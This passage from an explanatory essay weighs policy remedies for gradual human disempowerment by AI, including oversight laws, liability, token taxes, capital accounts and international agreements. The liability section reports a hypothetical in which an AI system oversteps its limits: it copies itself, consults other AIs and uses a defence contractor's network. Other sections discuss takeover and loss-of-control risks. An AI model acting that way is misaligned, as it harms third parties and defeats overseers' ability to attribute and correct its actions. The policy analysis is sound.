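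A useful record of objections would also separate objections to single decisions from objections to the system that makes them. Australians who took their Robodebt cases to a tribunal could get their own debts cancelled, but for years nobody's objection stopped the scheme.

People also supervise AI differently as they gain experience. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its AI system for programming. According to the version of the study in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step. They therefore appear to exercise less control when measured by approvals alone, but more when measured by interruptions alone. Neither measure shows whether the interruptions improved the result.

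When few people object, they may be satisfied or they may have given up. Organisations could find out which with drills, as hospitals test their backup generators. The owner of the furniture company could tell her purchasing system to use a different supplier for a week, then have her staff do the buying for a week, and record the delay and expense each time. If having staff do the buying became much more expensive every year, she would know that she was losing the ability to take the work back.

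Human influence over governments is harder to measure, and ordinary citizens may have little to begin with. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with opinion surveys and found that average citizens had little or no influence independent of rich people and interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals, which makes it difficult to tell whose opinion mattered. Studies of AI's effect on democracy would face the same difficulty whenever people and AI systems favoured the same policy.

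### Required human oversight

The best-known law requiring human oversight of AI is the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how much time an overseer should have for each decision.

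These duties were to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that technical standards weren't ready and that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive.

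California legislators have pursued a narrower rule that would bar employers from relying solely on software to dismiss someone. The governor vetoed one version in October 2025, and legislators returned to the idea in 2026. Such a rule would guarantee that a person takes part in each dismissal, but that person could be a manager who confirms 200 dismissals in a morning, with little time to review each one.

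Oversight laws ensure that someone has the legal authority to say no. Companies must pay reviewers and wait for their decisions. In the EU, the requirement also applies to foreign developers who sell there, so they can't undercut European rivals by ignoring it. European exporters could still lose customers to rivals without reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it, and a nominal review is an easy way around an oversight law.

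To help detect human reviews that exist only in name, regulators could plant known mistakes among the AI's decisions and count how many the reviewers catch. They could also require companies to publish how often reviewers change a decision. That figure would be misleading on its own, since a low rate might mean that the AI makes few mistakes, and a company could raise the rate by having reviewers change trivial details.

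### Liability

Liability lets a company decide how to prevent harm but makes it pay if it fails. In the earlier example, a large enough payment for each failure made it worthwhile for the company to keep a human reviewer. But liability can't deter a company beyond what it is able to pay, so a bill for 400 deters a firm with assets of 50 no more than a bill for 50 does. Compulsory insurance would help where damages could exceed a firm's assets.

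The EU gave member countries until 9 December 2026 to adopt a product liability directive that treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

A court also has to know who was responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes copies of itself and consults other companies' AI systems. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network. Each system still running claims that it followed instructions, others no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

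The A-corp proposal would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered, human-owned companies called A-corps. The register could also state what each agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000. Its proponents don't think a voluntary register would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, a dishonest agent could lie about its registration, and some customers would rather not know whether an agent is registered. Businesses would therefore have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, as banks check their customers' identities. A country could enforce this against foreign competitors by keeping unregistered agents out of its banks and markets.

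Liability is a good remedy for harm to identifiable victims. It does little about gradual disempowerment, because no court could decide how much one company owed for its small part in humanity's loss of influence, or whom it should pay.

### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI use at the point of sale. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill, which AI companies usually calculate by the token, a small unit of text. The government of the customer's country would receive the money, so countries without AI companies could collect it, and developers couldn't avoid it by moving their computers abroad.

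The tax would preserve a government's ability to pay for public services and support people without work. It would do much less to keep people employed, because it applies only to final consumers. The furniture company's purchasing software would be exempt, so the owner would have as much reason as before to dismiss her buyers. This conflicts with one of Irwin and colleagues' reasons for taxing automation, which is to remove AI's tax advantage over human workers.

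They also argue that tokens are a steadier basis for a tax than computing power. If a developer finds a way to write 1,000 tokens with half the computing power, a tax on computing power brings in half as much, while the number of tokens stays the same. But their tax is a percentage of the bill, so if the developer also halves its price, the token tax brings in half as much too. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

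A token tax would be difficult to collect. An AI company could report fewer tokens than it sold, so Irwin and colleagues suggest three checks. Cloud companies could verify the count from outside, tax officials could charge a standard amount for each type of model, or auditors could inspect the developer's systems. They say the first two need more research, so for now only the inspections, which are the most intrusive, would work. A business that ran a freely available model on its own computers could escape all three.

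A country that adopted the tax on its own might lose AI companies to countries with lower taxes. It might also face retaliation, since the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues propose that a group of countries act together. They want governments to pass the law while those governments still need their citizens, but suggest that the tax could wait to take effect until AI is producing transformative growth. The delay would limit the damage to a young industry, though a later government could repeal the tax before it collected anything.

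### Ownership of capital

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson suggests taxing AI to give everyone money that the law would require them to invest. They could spend the returns each year but not the original sum, so their income wouldn't depend on the government deciding every year to pay it again.

Alaska has tried something similar with oil. Its constitution protects the money in the state's Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Davidson's accounts would belong to individuals, whereas Alaskans don't own individual shares of the fund. Individual ownership should make the accounts harder to cut, but a government that could require people to invest could also change the withdrawal rules.

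His plan would protect people's incomes better than their influence. Suppose ordinary people receive 20% of all capital, it earns 5% a year, and they spend all their returns while other owners reinvest theirs. After 30 years, ordinary people own about 5% of all capital. They are no poorer, but they have lost most of their share of control. To keep that share, they would have to reinvest the same fraction of their returns as the other owners do, and they would need votes in the companies as well as dividends.

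The initial tax would fall mainly on AI companies and their owners, who might move elsewhere. Once people had the money, they could invest it abroad as well as at home, so they might profit from a rival country that adopted AI faster, an advantage few other remedies have.

### Limits on AI owning assets

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' right to own assets or take part in markets. Davidson, who is otherwise sceptical of their remedies, would also want a human to ultimately own any company run entirely by AI, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. The law in most places already treats AI systems as property rather than owners, so keeping this limit would require very little change at present.

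Arbel and colleagues also require human owners, but they want AI managers to control a company's money and computing power. They argue that an AI system with nothing to lose is hard to punish, so letting it control resources it needs for its goals gives it a reason to obey the law. This may deter lawbreaking, but it gives AI systems control over resources, which the limit is meant to prevent.

One answer to the gradual disempowerment objection is that the profits from automation have to go to someone, and that governments could tax the AI-run companies and share out the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an AI-run company grow only if it had a good record. This is reasonable as long as voters keep enough power to enact these measures, which is the main point in dispute.

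Competition between governments for business could also undermine a limit on what AI systems can own. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software, and a state that let AI systems own companies outright could collect fees from all over the world. Other places could refuse to recognise such companies, but they would lose some trade.

### AI delegates and faster democracy

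Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates, which would represent individual people, among their remedies because delegates could keep up with the competition that is replacing people. Unlike human reviewers, delegates would get faster as other AI did. They would also preserve a person's voice in decisions she has no time to study. Their main cost is computing power, which companies and states could afford more easily than citizens could. Giving every citizen an equally powerful delegate wouldn't remove that disadvantage unless a government also limited the computing power that companies and states could use.

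Delegates also have to represent people accurately. Researchers could compare a delegate's votes with the decisions its user makes after studying the same questions for a week. They should include questions in which the delegate's developer has a financial interest, such as AI regulation.

Elections every four or five years are slow compared with AI, so Kulveit and colleagues also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures. They recommend better forecasting too, including conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. But they say more direct democracy might not serve people better, because AI might already have changed what voters want.

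For culture, Sahoo proposes assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, with guaranteed places for minorities, that would set binding rules for types of AI product such as companions. The assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, which Sahoo accepts is too slow for AI, so companies would have to show that a new type of product was culturally safe and get permission before releasing it.

This would give the public a say before millions of people had grown attached to a product. But nobody knows how to show that something is culturally safe, and a strict assembly might have rejected the novel or the radio. Developers in a country with such assemblies would also release products later than foreign rivals, and people could often use the rivals' products online. To address this, Sahoo proposes an international body through which countries would accept each other's approvals, so a developer that met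 the standard once could sell in all of them.

### International agreement on pace

Most of these remedies would be easier to keep if competitors adopted them too. An agreement to slow AI would leave time to build the other protections, but everyone who joined would give up some of AI's benefits for a while. It would last only if countries outside it couldn't catch up, or if its members could penalize countries for staying out.

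Governments had taken only small steps by autumn 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the United States also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone may develop AI or hand decisions to it.

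A stronger agreement would need a way to verify that countries were complying. American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles, but inspectors can't directly observe a general's ability to overrule a computer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect a subtle loss of control until they had already ceded their authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems. Countries could more easily verify limits on large data centres. These limits would slow the development of new AI but wouldn't stop an army from relying too heavily on the systems it already had.

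### Act now or respond later?

Kulveit and colleagues are not optimistic about their own list. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", and they wrote in 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They also think researchers lack a convincing picture of a society where people still have meaningful influence even though very capable AI runs much of it. The later proposals for taxes, registers and assemblies are much more detailed, but each deals with one part of the problem and nobody has tried any of them at scale.

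Davidson draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that people might notice a coup or an AI takeover too late to stop it, so work on those risks is urgent. He thinks work on gradual disempowerment can wait until people understand it better and have powerful AI to help. He adds that if everyone stood to lose everything, everyone would have very strong reasons to fix the problem. He also thinks some of the proposed limits could do harm, because preventing well-aligned AI from replacing people might lead to worse decisions.

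The strongest reply is that the means of correction may weaken first. People correct governments and companies through votes, strikes, courts and public argument, all of which Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to undermine. The policy myopia that Sahoo describes would also make a slow loss easy to neglect. Davidson's point about incentives is weaker if people stay comfortable. In his own attempt to make the scenario convincing, leaders fail to coordinate partly because they aren't going to die and so have no strong selfish reason to act.

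Whether waiting is better depends on how likely people are to lose the ability to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting now brings a loss of 10. Waiting brings a loss of only 4 if people can still act, because they know more by then, but a loss of 100 if they can't. If p is the chance that they can't, the expected loss from waiting is 4 + 96p, which is less than 10 only when p is below about 6%. Davidson could accept this reasoning and argue that p is smaller than that, or that the loss from acting too early is much greater than 10.

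Whether to wait can depend on the remedy. Davidson's case for waiting is convincing for a ban on AI in most jobs, which would be expensive and hard to design today. Keeping the present limits on what AI systems can own takes little effort, and it is easier to refuse them property than to take it back. Measurement is the least suited to waiting, because a drill run in 2035 can't show how easily people could have overruled their AI systems in 2026.
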